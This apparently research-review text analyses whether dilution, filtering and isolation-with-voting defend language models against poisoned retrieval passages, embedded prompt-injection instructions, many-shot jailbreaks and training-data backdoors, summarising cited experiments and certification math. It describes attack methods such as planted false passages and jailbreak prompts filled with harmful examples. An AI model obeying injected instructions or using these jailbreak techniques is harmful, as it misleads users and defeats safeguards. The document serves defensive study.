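An adversary can easily respond to knowledge expansion by planting more texts. Zou and colleagues found that when a system read 50 passages per question, planting more texts raised the attack's success rate again. To keep even five planted texts to a 1% share, a system would have to read 500 passages for every question, most of them barely relevant. Removing exact duplicates did not help either, because no two planted texts were identical.

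### Passages that answer the question

Genuine passages, like clean training data, should help mainly when they contradict the false claim. Suppose a user asks who hosted the first football World Cup, and a planted passage names Brazil. A genuine passage that names Uruguay should help more than one about the tournament's trophy, which doesn't contradict the planted answer.

In a prompt with five false passages and 45 genuine ones, 10% of the passages are false. But if only five of the genuine passages answer the question, half of the passages that answer it are false.

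Passages that state the answer can be scarce even in a clean collection. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the relevance of the five top-ranked texts for each of 50 questions. For most questions, it judged fewer than three to be relevant. A single planted passage may therefore compete with only one or two relevant genuine passages.

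Zhang and colleagues then tested a more targeted form of dilution, which they call correct knowledge expansion. For each question, they planted one false passage, added five passages that stated the correct answer, and had the model read ten passages instead of five. They tested plain false passages like those of Zou and colleagues, and two kinds written to mislead the model even when other passages contradicted them. The table gives the attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini as the reader.

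| Planted passage | Questions | Five passages read | Ten read, including five correct ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Natural Questions | 69% | 14% |
| Plain | HotpotQA | 83% | 1% |
| Plain | MS-MARCO | 69% | 17% |
| Stronger | Natural Questions | 95–97% | 80–81% |
| Stronger | HotpotQA | 97–98% | 74% |
| Stronger | MS-MARCO | 92–96% | 72–77% |

The correct passages worked well against plain false passages. In that test, the model read twice as many passages, and half of them now stated the answer. The increase in passages is unlikely to explain the whole drop. On HotpotQA, Zou and colleagues' attack still succeeded 41% of the time at the same 10% corrupted share, when the genuine passages were whatever the retriever found. That comparison is only suggestive, since the two studies used different models and different numbers of planted passages.

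The stronger passages still succeeded in roughly three out of four cases, although at least five passages contradicted each of them. Ordinary dilution had even less effect, as the stronger passages' success rates stayed about the same when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of passages read from 5 to 30. One passage would always lose a majority vote against five, but a model that reads all the passages together need not decide by counting them, and one passage can change how much weight the model gives the others. As with an average, there is no fixed limit on the influence of a single input. One way to impose a limit is to have the model read the passages separately and then take a vote among its answers.

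Correct knowledge expansion also requires the defender to know which questions the adversary will target and what the right answers are. That may be feasible for a company whose customers keep asking the same few hundred questions, but it is much harder for a system that answers questions about anything on the web.

### Answers the model already knew

A language model also has knowledge from its training, which might protect it when the passages disagree. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested this with 100 questions about common misconceptions. Without passages, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Each model then answered again after reading three shuffled passages, of which none, one, two or all were misleading. The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable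 information if the passages conflicted. The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that each model abandoned.

| Misleading passages among three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Both models did worse as the misleading share rose, and the effect across the four conditions was statistically significant for each. The differences between one condition and the next are too small to interpret. For GPT-4o, the difference between no misleading passages and one was three questions out of 74. There were always three passages in total, so the number and share of misleading ones rose together.

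GPT-4o abandoned 28 of its 74 correct answers even when it read only clean passages. Yigit-Sert collected these passages automatically from Wikipedia and suggests that some were noisy or incomplete. The scoring probably contributed too, because it counted an answer as wrong if it omitted the correct fact, even if it stated nothing false. Yigit-Sert also rated how assertive each wrong answer was, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. GPT-4o's wrong answers were more definite with three misleading passages than with three clean ones, averaging 1.6 points higher. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers after clean passages must have averaged at most 0.4, so most of them were hedged.

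Genuine passages that don't settle a question can therefore make a model less willing to state what it knows. A defender who adds weakly relevant passages to outweigh a possible attack may make the model answer less often across all questions, including those that nobody has attacked.

### Models that decline to answer

Some newer models seem to handle corrupted passages by refusing to answer. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, tested six models against five kinds of attack, using two of the question sets above. They sorted the responses into those that followed a planted false answer, abstentions, and all other answers, including any correct ones.

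| Model | Followed a planted answer | Abstained | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models (two Gemma models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5) | 40–95% | 0–55% | 5–48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32–57% | 21–49% | 3–41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3–10% | 88–97% | 0–2% |

The ranges cover the different attacks and question sets. The choice of model made more difference than the choice of attack. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the six models, rarely gave the adversary's answer, but it almost never gave a correct one either. It usually abstained, and answers other than the adversary's made up at most 2% of its responses. These figures come only from poisoned collections, so they do not show how often the model would have abstained with clean passages.

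Abstaining is usually safer than repeating a falsehood, particularly about medicine or money, but it still gives the adversary a different kind of success. In the NIST taxonomy, an attack on the integrity of the answers becomes an attack on the availability of the service. Cui and Liu cite earlier work in which a single planted document reliably made a system refuse questions the adversary had chosen. A company could plant such a document to stop a shopping assistant from answering questions about a rival's product.

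Reading more passages generally made the models abstain less often, but their answers did not reliably improve. On MS-MARCO, whose texts come from the open web, fewer abstentions often came with more answers in the third group, which Cui and Liu call confusion. On Natural Questions, whose texts come from Wikipedia, the models kept giving planted answers at a high rate under most attacks. Most of these changes levelled off after about five passages. This experiment is a weaker test of dilution than Zou and colleagues' experiment because some of the additional passages may have been corrupted.

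### Genuine documents that are out of date

Authentic documents can also mislead. Medical guidance changes, courts overturn precedents, and software companies withdraw features, but the old documents remain in circulation. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 such reversals from dated official sources. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then gave the model one document that had been correct when published but no longer was.

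A single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers by GPT-5.5, a far stronger model than those in most of the earlier experiments. However, the wording of the prompt can account for a good part of such effects. In a separate test on medical questions, an outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the prompt merely presented the document, but 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow it.

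RAG systems commonly include a similar instruction, since their purpose is to answer from the documents. Zou and colleagues, for example, told the model to answer from the passages and to admit it if the answer was not there. Such an instruction makes a model more useful when the passages are right. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. But the instruction also discourages the model from using its own knowledge to reject a bad passage.

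Ideally, a model would give more weight to credible passages, so that one current official document could outweigh several old ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether dates make this possible. They showed models the same old document and dated the question either while the guidance still applied or after it was withdrawn. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

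This suggests that adding one passage that explains when and why earlier guidance was withdrawn may help more than adding several that only repeat the new guidance. Ahmed and colleagues put the information in the prompt and did not test it as one passage among many, so this remains a guess.

One experiment tested a retriever that favours recent documents, using sets of one current document and two outdated ones. When the dates were accurate, this retriever reduced the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The gain was small without dates, and wrong dates could make the retriever favour outdated documents. In an open collection, an adversary can put any date on a document, so dates are evidence of credibility only if someone has verified them.

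### False claims and embedded instructions

The planted passages discussed so far make claims about the world. Others contain instructions to the model, for example to ignore everything else and give a particular answer. This is called prompt injection.

The difference between a claim and an instruction matters for dilution because only a claim can be true or false. If one passage places a town in the wrong county, five accurate passages are evidence against it. But if a passage instructs the model to name the wrong county, the model may know the right one from the accurate passages and still follow the instruction. Retrieving more passages about the town does not address whether the model treats retrieved text as a command.

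Zhang and colleagues found that when a model read five passages, one with an embedded instruction succeeded 64% to 95% of the time across four OpenAI models and three question sets. A plain false claim succeeded 52% to 83% of the time. The researchers did not include embedded instructions when they tested adding correct passages, so the argument that dilution cannot counter them rests on reasoning more than on measurement. A long prompt might still weaken an instruction by drawing the model's attention elsewhere, but a defender could not rely on this incidental effect.

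Filtering works better against embedded instructions, because an instruction looks out of place in a reference document. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check each retrieved passage for explicit instructions and removed those it flagged. This cut the instructions' success rate from 85–95% to 5–6%. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the passages helped much less. With GPT-4 Turbo, it lowered the success rate by 15 to 20 percentage points, to between 57% and 78%.

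The same filter flagged at most 10% of the stronger false claims, which still succeeded 92% to 98% of the time. It looks for commands, and a confident false statement about a county doesn't contain one. A defender therefore needs different protection for each kind of passage. The five correct passages also did little to stop the stronger false claims.

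## Can good examples in a prompt cancel harmful ones?

Good examples in a prompt can cancel some or all of the effect of harmful ones. Dilution therefore works better in prompts than in training, where clean examples usually don't weaken a backdoor's response to its trigger. The number of good examples needed depends on how strongly each kind influences the model and on where the examples appear. In one experiment, a refusal at the start of a prompt barely weakened an attack, while the same refusal at the end almost stopped it.

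### Many-shot jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means getting a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, an adversary fills the prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the real request. The model tends to continue the pattern. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed that the attack had become practical because developers had greatly lengthened the prompts that models accept. The attack failed on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256.

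The researchers tracked the probability P that a model gives to a harmful answer after n examples. On average, its negative logarithm followed a power law,

−log P = Cn^(−p) + K,

where C, p and K are constants fitted to the results. C reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is at the outset, and p how quickly the model learns from the examples. Learning from harmless examples, such as trivia questions with answers, followed the same kind of law. The attack therefore probably exploits a model's general ability to learn from a prompt, which developers do not want to remove.

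Ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely at first but did not reduce p, so an adversary could compensate with more examples. Schaeffer, a co-author, reports that training models specifically against the attack also only raised the number of examples needed. Modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

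Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B, but found that fine-tuning did slow the model's learning from harmful examples. They used about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper answer. They also tried removing the markers that identify the speaker, which forces an attacker to improvise labels. The table gives the percentage of appropriate answers after 48 bad examples, or after 28 bad examples for one of the three sets of harmful questions. The ranges cover two judge models and, in the first row, all three sets.

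| Attack | Original model | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 54–79% | 99–100% | 96–99% | 97–100% |
| Insults to the user | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded where earlier attempts failed because it included attacks with improvised labels. Without those, the training helped only against the kinds of attack it included. On one set of questions, harmful answers still became slowly more likely as examples were added, and the researchers estimate that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples. That is about four times as much text as this small model accepts, but many newer models accept far longer prompts. The training also made replies in ordinary conversations less appealing to the judges, who preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's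 18% to 23% in side-by-side comparisons.

### Examples as evidence

This kind of fine-tuning weakens each harmful example, whereas dilution tries to outweigh harmful examples with good ones. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, propose a formula for how good and harmful examples combine. They treat a model as if it had a safe mode and a harmful mode, and each example as evidence about which mode applies. They call an example benign if its answer is more likely in the safe mode than in the harmful one.

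Let λ be the probability of the harmful mode before the model reads any examples. Safety training makes λ small. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds of the harmful mode by the ratio of its probability in the harmful mode to its probability in the safe mode. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With k_h harmful and k_b benign examples, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

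L = L₀ + k_h·α − k_b·β, where L₀ = log(λ/(1 − λ)).

Here α is the average evidence from a harmful example and β the average evidence from a benign one. The probability of the harmful mode is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), and the probability of a harmful answer rises with it.

The benign examples exactly cancel the harmful ones when k_b·β = k_h·α, which takes α/β benign examples for each harmful one. If the prompt contains k examples and a share r of them are harmful, the formula becomes

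L = L₀ + k(rα − (1 − r)β).

If the harmful share r stays the same, a longer prompt is more dangerous when r is above β/(α + β) and safer when r is below it. The table illustrates this with the invented values L₀ = −3, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

| Harmful examples | Benign examples | Harmful share | Log-odds | Probability of the harmful mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | −1 | 27% |
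| 8 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 73% |
| 8 | 8 | 50% | −1 | 27% |
| 16 | 16 | 50% | 1 | 73% |
| 8 | 16 | 33% | −3 | 5% |
| 16 | 32 | 33% | −3 | 5% |

In a prompt with eight harmful examples, adding eight benign ones cuts the probability from 73% to 27%. Doubling both numbers keeps the share of harmful examples at 50% but raises the probability back to 73%. The length of the prompt makes no difference only when that share is one third, which is β/(α + β) for these values. The result therefore depends on the balance between k_h·α and k_b·β and on the prior L₀, so neither the count nor the share of harmful examples is enough to predict it.

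### Separating count from share in a prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models that read both images and text. The table shows attack success rates with image prompts for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each mixed prompt contained eight examples.

| Harmful examples | Benign examples | Harmful share | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 26.3% | 15.8% |
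| 4 | 0 | 100% | 49.2% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 40.8% | 30.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 25% | 27.1% | 16.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 75% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 57.7% | 44.5% |
| 12 | 0 | 100% | 65.0% | 52.2% |

The attack sometimes worked without any examples, probably because the researchers had subtly altered the image in the final request to provoke a harmful answer.

Both the number of harmful examples and their share of all examples affected how often attacks succeeded. When all the examples were harmful, increasing their number from four to twelve raised the success rate against Qwen from 49% to 65%. Adding four benign examples to four harmful ones halved the harmful share and cut the rate from 49% to 41%. The same addition lowered GPT-5.4's rate by only 3 percentage points, about as much as its results varied between runs. With two harmful and six benign examples, both models were about as safe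 as with no examples.

If the harmful mode always gives a harmful answer and the safe mode never does, the first three rows imply that α is roughly 0.25 and β roughly 0.08 for Qwen, so it takes about three benign examples to offset one harmful one. The formula then predicts a 26% success rate for two harmful and six benign examples, close to the measured 27%. But it predicts 72% for eight harmful examples and 88% for twelve, well above the measured 58% and 65%. This may be because later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, or because the model sometimes refuses even in the harmful mode.

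Zhang and colleagues checked this more formally by fitting a similar formula to some of their results and using it to predict the rest. The predictions were off by about 3 percentage points on average. However, the formula had separate terms for the count and the share of harmful examples, so its accuracy supports the simple sum only indirectly.

The content of the examples mattered even when their count and share were fixed. Eight harmful examples from one category of harm succeeded against Qwen 46% of the time, while eight from eight categories succeeded 62% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 31% and 46%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to similar examples partly repeating the same evidence. Anil and colleagues had similarly found that examples about discrimination did not make Claude 2.0 produce deceptive content, but a mixture of every category except deception worked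 as well as examples of deception.

### Helpful examples and safe examples

A good example can be a refusal of a harmful request or a helpful answer to a harmless one. The second kind might teach the model to be helpful and harmless, or simply to comply with whatever a user asks. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested helpful answers to harmless requests. They kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, and measured how often four models complied with harmful requests. They then fitted

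log-odds of compliance = b₀ + b₁·log(N_h + 1) + b₂·log(N_b + 1),

where N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A negative b₂ means that the harmless examples dilute the harmful ones.

| Model | b₂ | Effect of harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Less harmful compliance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Less harmful compliance |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | No significant effect |
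| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slightly more harmful compliance |

If the logarithms are natural, 31 harmless examples would roughly halve the odds of harmful compliance in Gemma and Llama. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied in any condition, so the increase matters little in practice. These tests put the harmful examples last, where they were most effective, so the tests may understate the effect of dilution.

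Whether harmless examples make a model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests can depend on how it was trained. Dai and Patel also tested earlier versions of OLMo. In the version trained only on worked examples, harmless demonstrations increased compliance with harmful requests (b₂ = +0.092). This effect disappeared after the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the evidence formula, β was negative for the earlier version, so adding more of these "good" examples would have helped the adversary. A defender should therefore test the examples on the particular model, or use refusals, which show directly how to treat a harmful request.

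### Diminishing returns

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that evidence in a prompt accumulates less than linearly. They showed models up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a particular persona, such as a psychopath, and measured how likely the next answer was to match it. The log-odds of a matching answer after N examples were approximately

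L = b + γN^(1−δ),

where b is the prior, γ is the strength of the evidence, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. A fuller version, with a term for direct changes to the model's internal state, predicted held-out results for Llama-3.1-8B with a correlation of 0.98.

The formula follows from the power law for learning in a prompt. After many examples of a behaviour, a model assigns the next one a higher probability and so learns less from it. If the information in the nth example falls as n^(−δ), the total over the first N examples is roughly N^(1−δ)/(1 − δ).

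The persona becomes more likely than not when L reaches zero, which happens at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−δ)).

If δ is one half, safety training that doubles the size of the negative prior quadruples the number of examples an adversary needs. But the number remains finite, which fits the finding that safety training delays many-shot jailbreaking without preventing it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested only prompts in which every example supported the same behaviour, so applying their formula to mixed prompts is an extrapolation. In their derivation, the discount depends on the total number of examples. If harmful and benign examples carry equal weight, the evidence for harmful behaviour would then be

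γ(k_h − k_b)/(k_h + k_b)^δ.

Suppose γ is 1, δ is one half, and a prompt contains 100 harmful examples. The evidence is then 100/√100 = 10. Another harmful example raises it to 10.05, while a benign one lowers it to 9.85, a change about three times as large. Under this formula, an example has more effect when the prompt already favours the other side. That helps a defender responding to a long attack, but it equally helps an adversary who adds harmful examples to a prompt full of benign ones.

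The advantage is limited, because the defender still needs 100 benign examples to bring the evidence back to zero. Diminishing returns therefore can't explain how a single refusal could stop an attack that uses dozens of harmful examples.

### Adding the last example

The position of an example can matter much more than diminishing returns. Dai and Patel always used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples but varied their order. Harmful compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the request. Moving them to the start reduced it by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. The simple sum of α and β terms leaves out position, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the order of the examples in their mixed prompts.

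Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, used this effect as a defence by adding one fixed example, a harmful question followed by a refusal, to prompts containing 32 harmful examples. The table gives the attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B.

| Position of the refusal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% |
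| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the final request | 4.2% |

An earlier defence that inserted ten safe examples into the prompt reduced the rate only to 55%. With the refusal at the end, the rate stayed at or below 4.2% as the number of harmful examples rose to 256, although the harmful share of the examples was then above 99%. (The study gives the undefended rate of 63.5% for 32 harmful examples in one place and for 64 in another, but this hardly affects the comparison.)

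Chen and colleagues explain the result by treating examples in a prompt as small fine-tuning steps. As harmful examples accumulated, the model's internal state moved steadily away from the region associated with refusal. They argue that one explicit refusal produces a large step back because safety training has taught the model to refuse many different requests in much the same way. This may explain why a refusal has a strong effect, but the table shows that it also needs to come last.

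In tests, adding the refusal had little effect on how the model handled harmless requests, even though its position after the user's actual request could have made the model refuse everything or answer the wrong question. Wrongful refusals rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another, and scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

A company that runs a model as a service can usually add text, such as an example refusal, after the user's message, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave that text out. An adversary could also tell the model in advance to ignore any later examples. Adding more good examples may do little against that instruction, just as accurate passages may do little against an instruction embedded in a retrieved document.

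### The cost of adding benign examples

Zhang and colleagues tested benign examples as a defence against prompts containing eight harmful examples. Adding five benign examples to every prompt cut the attack's success against Qwen3-VL-8B from 57.7% to 38.1%. It also lowered the model's average score on ordinary benchmarks, which involved no attack, from 72.1 to 70.3. In another test, eight benign examples lowered a larger Qwen model's score on visual mathematics problems from 79.0 to 75.6. The researchers attribute these losses to overloading the prompt.

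They therefore developed a selective defence, in which a separate detector estimates how risky each prompt is. The system leaves low-risk prompts alone, adds benign examples to uncertain ones just before the final request, and refuses the riskiest. This reduced the attack's success rate to 25.6%, about the rate with no examples, and kept the average benchmark score at 71.5.

Dilution accounts for only part of that reduction. The system refused about a quarter of the harmful prompts. Without those refusals, the attack succeeded 34.9% of the time, not much less than the 38.1% when benign examples were always added. Selecting which prompts to dilute therefore helped mainly by preserving performance on ordinary tasks. The additional safety came mostly from refusals, which are closer to filtering than to dilution.

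The defence also depends on the detector. When adversaries altered their prompts to look less risky, the attack's success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.8%, higher than when the system added benign examples to every prompt without using the detector. A more robust detector lowered it only to 40.8%. An operator who expects such attacks may do better to add the examples to every prompt and accept slightly worse performance on ordinary tasks.

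## When does splitting the inputs and voting give a guarantee?

A system can guarantee its answer against a limited number of corrupted inputs if it processes the inputs in separate groups and then votes on the groups' answers. This separation, known as isolation, confines each corrupted input to one group, so it can change at most one vote. The guarantee holds only if groups with the right answer outnumber the corrupted ones. Splitting the inputs also lowers accuracy, because each group has only part of the information.

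### One model for each part of the training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies isolation to training data. The method assigns each example to one part of the dataset using a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the example's content into a number. The researchers train a separate model on each part, and the ensemble gives the answer with the most votes. Because the assignment depends only on the example itself, adding or removing an example changes only one part. If the examples were dealt out in order, one insertion would shift all the later ones and could affect every model. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so the researchers sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds.

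Suppose that 1,001 models vote on an input, with 700 choosing one answer and 301 another. A corrupted example can at worst move one model from the winning answer to the losing one, which narrows the gap by two votes. After 199 such changes the vote is 501 to 500 and the answer stands. With one more it is 500 to 501. The ensemble's answer therefore survives any 199 corrupted examples, whatever they contain. In general, the certificate is

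(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2, rounded down,

with one vote subtracted from the gap first if the runner-up would win a tie. An adversary who edits an existing example removes it from one part and may insert the new version into another, so an edit counts as two changes. The same vote therefore withstands 99 edits.

A defender can compute this number without a clean dataset for comparison. If the models vote 700 to 301 and an attacker added or removed at most 199 examples, clean data would have produced the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes, and they may all make the same ones.

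### What the smaller datasets cost

Each of the 1,001 models trains on only about a thousandth of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image datasets. The last column shows how many training images could be added or removed while the ensemble's answer was still guaranteed to be correct for at least half of the test images.

| Images | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
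|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| Photographs of objects | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs of objects | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Photographs of objects | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so splitting the data finely does little harm. For photographs, using more models weakened the guarantee for the typical image, because models trained on so little data agreed less often on the right answer.

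Language models need far more data than image classifiers. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that data among 1,001 models would leave each with about 260 million tokens, which at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for only 13 million parameters. An ensemble of models that small would make a poor general assistant, even if its votes were robust.

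With ten parts, each could support a model of 1.3 billion parameters, but even a unanimous vote would guarantee the result against at most five corrupted documents. The protection might be greater in practice, because the guarantee assumes that one corrupted document is enough to control a model, whereas Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few to plant their gibberish backdoor and 250 were enough. If that held in each part, an adversary who could choose which parts the documents went into would need about 1,500 to control six of the ten models. A developer with ten times as much data could train 100 models of the same size, and the adversary would need roughly ten times as many documents. Extra clean data would then protect the ensemble, though it did almost nothing to protect a single model in that study. The ensemble would still be little more capable than one small model. These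 estimates are only arithmetic, since Levine and Feizi tested image classifiers and no language models.

Splitting reduces accuracy much less when the adversary can corrupt only part of each example. In a variant for cases where only the labels might be false, Levine and Feizi let every model learn from all the images without their labels and split only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models, the vote on photographs was 89% accurate, and the vote on a typical image withstood 392 false labels. A language-model developer might similarly start every voter from one model pretrained on trusted text and split only the fine-tuning data. That would not protect against corruption in the pretraining data, because every voter would inherit a backdoor in the shared model.

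### How much corruption could any defence withstand?

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit that applies to every defence. Take a particular input, and let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learner would usually answer it correctly. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can withstand more than about

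N/n

corrupted examples, up to a constant factor. It assumes an adversary who can both add and remove examples and who knows what the clean data looks like.

The argument compares two possible versions of the truth, U and V, that call for different answers to the input. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that U and V assign to any event involving one example. If δ is 0.01, each example provides very little evidence about which version is true, so a learner needs on the order of 1/δ, or 100, examples to tell. An adversary can make data drawn from U look exactly like data drawn from V by changing a fraction δ of it. In a set of 10,000 examples, that means about 100 changes, which equals N/n with N = 10,000 and n = 100. If changing a small fraction of the examples can make one version look like the other, the two must also be hard to tell apart from clean data.

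Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified tasks: matching groups of examples to their labels, memorising unrelated facts, and classifying points drawn from bell curves. The memorisation task is the most useful for understanding dilution. Suppose a dataset covers m unrelated facts equally often. A learner needs about m random examples before it is likely to have seen any given fact, so n is about m. The limit N/m is then the number of examples that state a given fact, and an adversary can win by overwriting those examples.

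More clean data therefore raises the limit if it adds examples of the task itself. Doubling the examples of every fact doubles N/m. Adding examples of new facts increases N and m in proportion, so the limit stays the same, just as adding source code and fiction would not help outweigh false articles about vaccines.

Splitting and voting comes within a constant factor of the conjectured limit. If N training examples are split into parts of n, each just large enough for a model to learn the task, there are N/n parts. The certificate is then N/n times half the winner's lead, measured as a fraction of the votes. With 1,000 parts and a lead of 40%, the certificate is 200. Ordinary training can fall far below the limit, since adding clean data barely protected Souly and colleagues' models.

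The conjecture also implies that learning more from each example should improve robustness as much as collecting more examples. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the voting models on automatically altered copies of their images. On photographs, the new models needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy, so the researchers could use twice as many models, and the ensemble withstood roughly twice as many corrupted images. On traffic signs, the number of corrupted images it withstood more than tripled.

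The researchers also examined an apparent counterexample. A defence that compares an image with its nearest neighbours had withstood more corruption than partitioning. If the conjecture is right, that defence must contain a more efficient learner. When the researchers extracted a learner from it and used it in their voting ensemble, the ensemble was about as robust as the original defence. These results support the conjecture, but it has not yet been proved for realistic tasks.

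### Isolating retrieved passages

Isolation is easier to apply to retrieved documents because, for many questions, a language model that can already read needs only one good passage to find the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which shows the model each passage separately and asks it to answer or reply "I don't know". Combining these answers is harder than counting votes for fixed options, because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest".

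One of their methods counts keywords. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each word at most once per answer, so a malicious passage can't raise a word's count by repeating it. It keeps the words that appear often enough and asks the model to answer the question from those words alone. In the settings for short answers, a word must appear in three answers or in 20% of those that weren't "I don't know", whichever is fewer. If eight passages produce an answer and only one answer names Mount Fuji, the system drops "Fuji" because its count of one is below the threshold of 1.6. But if only five passages produce an answer, the threshold falls to one and "Fuji" reaches the final prompt alongside "Everest". The filter therefore needs at least five genuine answers to remove a word that appears only in a single malicious one.

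The other method combines the answers while the model is writing them. At each step, the system takes the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token after reading each passage separately, and adds them up across passages. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so a corrupted passage can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most 1. If the nine genuine passages give "Everest" a total of 6.5 and the next candidate 1.2, one corrupted passage cannot change the choice. When the gap is small, the system can instead use the token that the model would choose with no passages.

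Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of several sets, with ten passages from Google Search per question. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 using the keyword method. RealtimeQA contains questions about current events.

| Corruption | RealtimeQA, read together | RealtimeQA, isolated | Natural Questions, read together | Natural Questions, isolated |
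|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 64% | 57% | 56% |
| One passage with a false claim | 9% | 64% | 33% | 55% |
| One passage with an embedded instruction | 1% | 64% | 2% | 55% |
| Any single passage (guaranteed) | none | 34% | none | 31% |

Isolating the inputs worked as well against embedded instructions as against false claims, because an isolated command can affect only one answer.

The last row gives the share of questions for which the researchers could prove that the answer would be correct whatever one corrupted passage contained. This share is much lower than the accuracy under the two attacks, either because stronger attacks exist or because the proof underestimates the method's robustness. The researchers computed it from clean passages and known correct answers, so it measures the method's reliability on a test set. Unlike the vote among 1,001 models, it does not certify a particular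 new answer.

Retrieving more passages raised both ordinary and guaranteed accuracy, but the gains were small beyond ten passages because lower-ranked ones added little relevant information. The guarantee weakened as more passages were corrupted, and disappeared when five of the ten were corrupted.

### Votes count, not passages

Genuine passages protect a vote only if they answer the question. Suppose a system retrieves 50 passages. Five are malicious, and only four of the 45 genuine ones state the answer. The model replies "I don't know" to the other 41 genuine ones. If the system ignores those replies, the malicious passages win by five votes to four, although they are only 10% of what it retrieved. If it counts them, "I don't know" wins with 41 votes, and the adversary has still prevented a correct answer. Retrieving 50 more passages would help only if at least two of them stated the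 answer.

This probably explains a disappointing test of isolation in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026). Qian planted one malicious passage for each of 3,452 questions in a collection of 361,000 passages and had Llama 2 answer from each retrieved passage separately. The system then took a majority vote, counting answers with similar meanings as the same.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Time per answer |
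|---|---|---|
| None (five passages read together) | 57.5% | 1× |
| Isolation and voting, five passages | 38.2% | 5× |
| Isolation and voting, ten passages | 31.4% | 10× |
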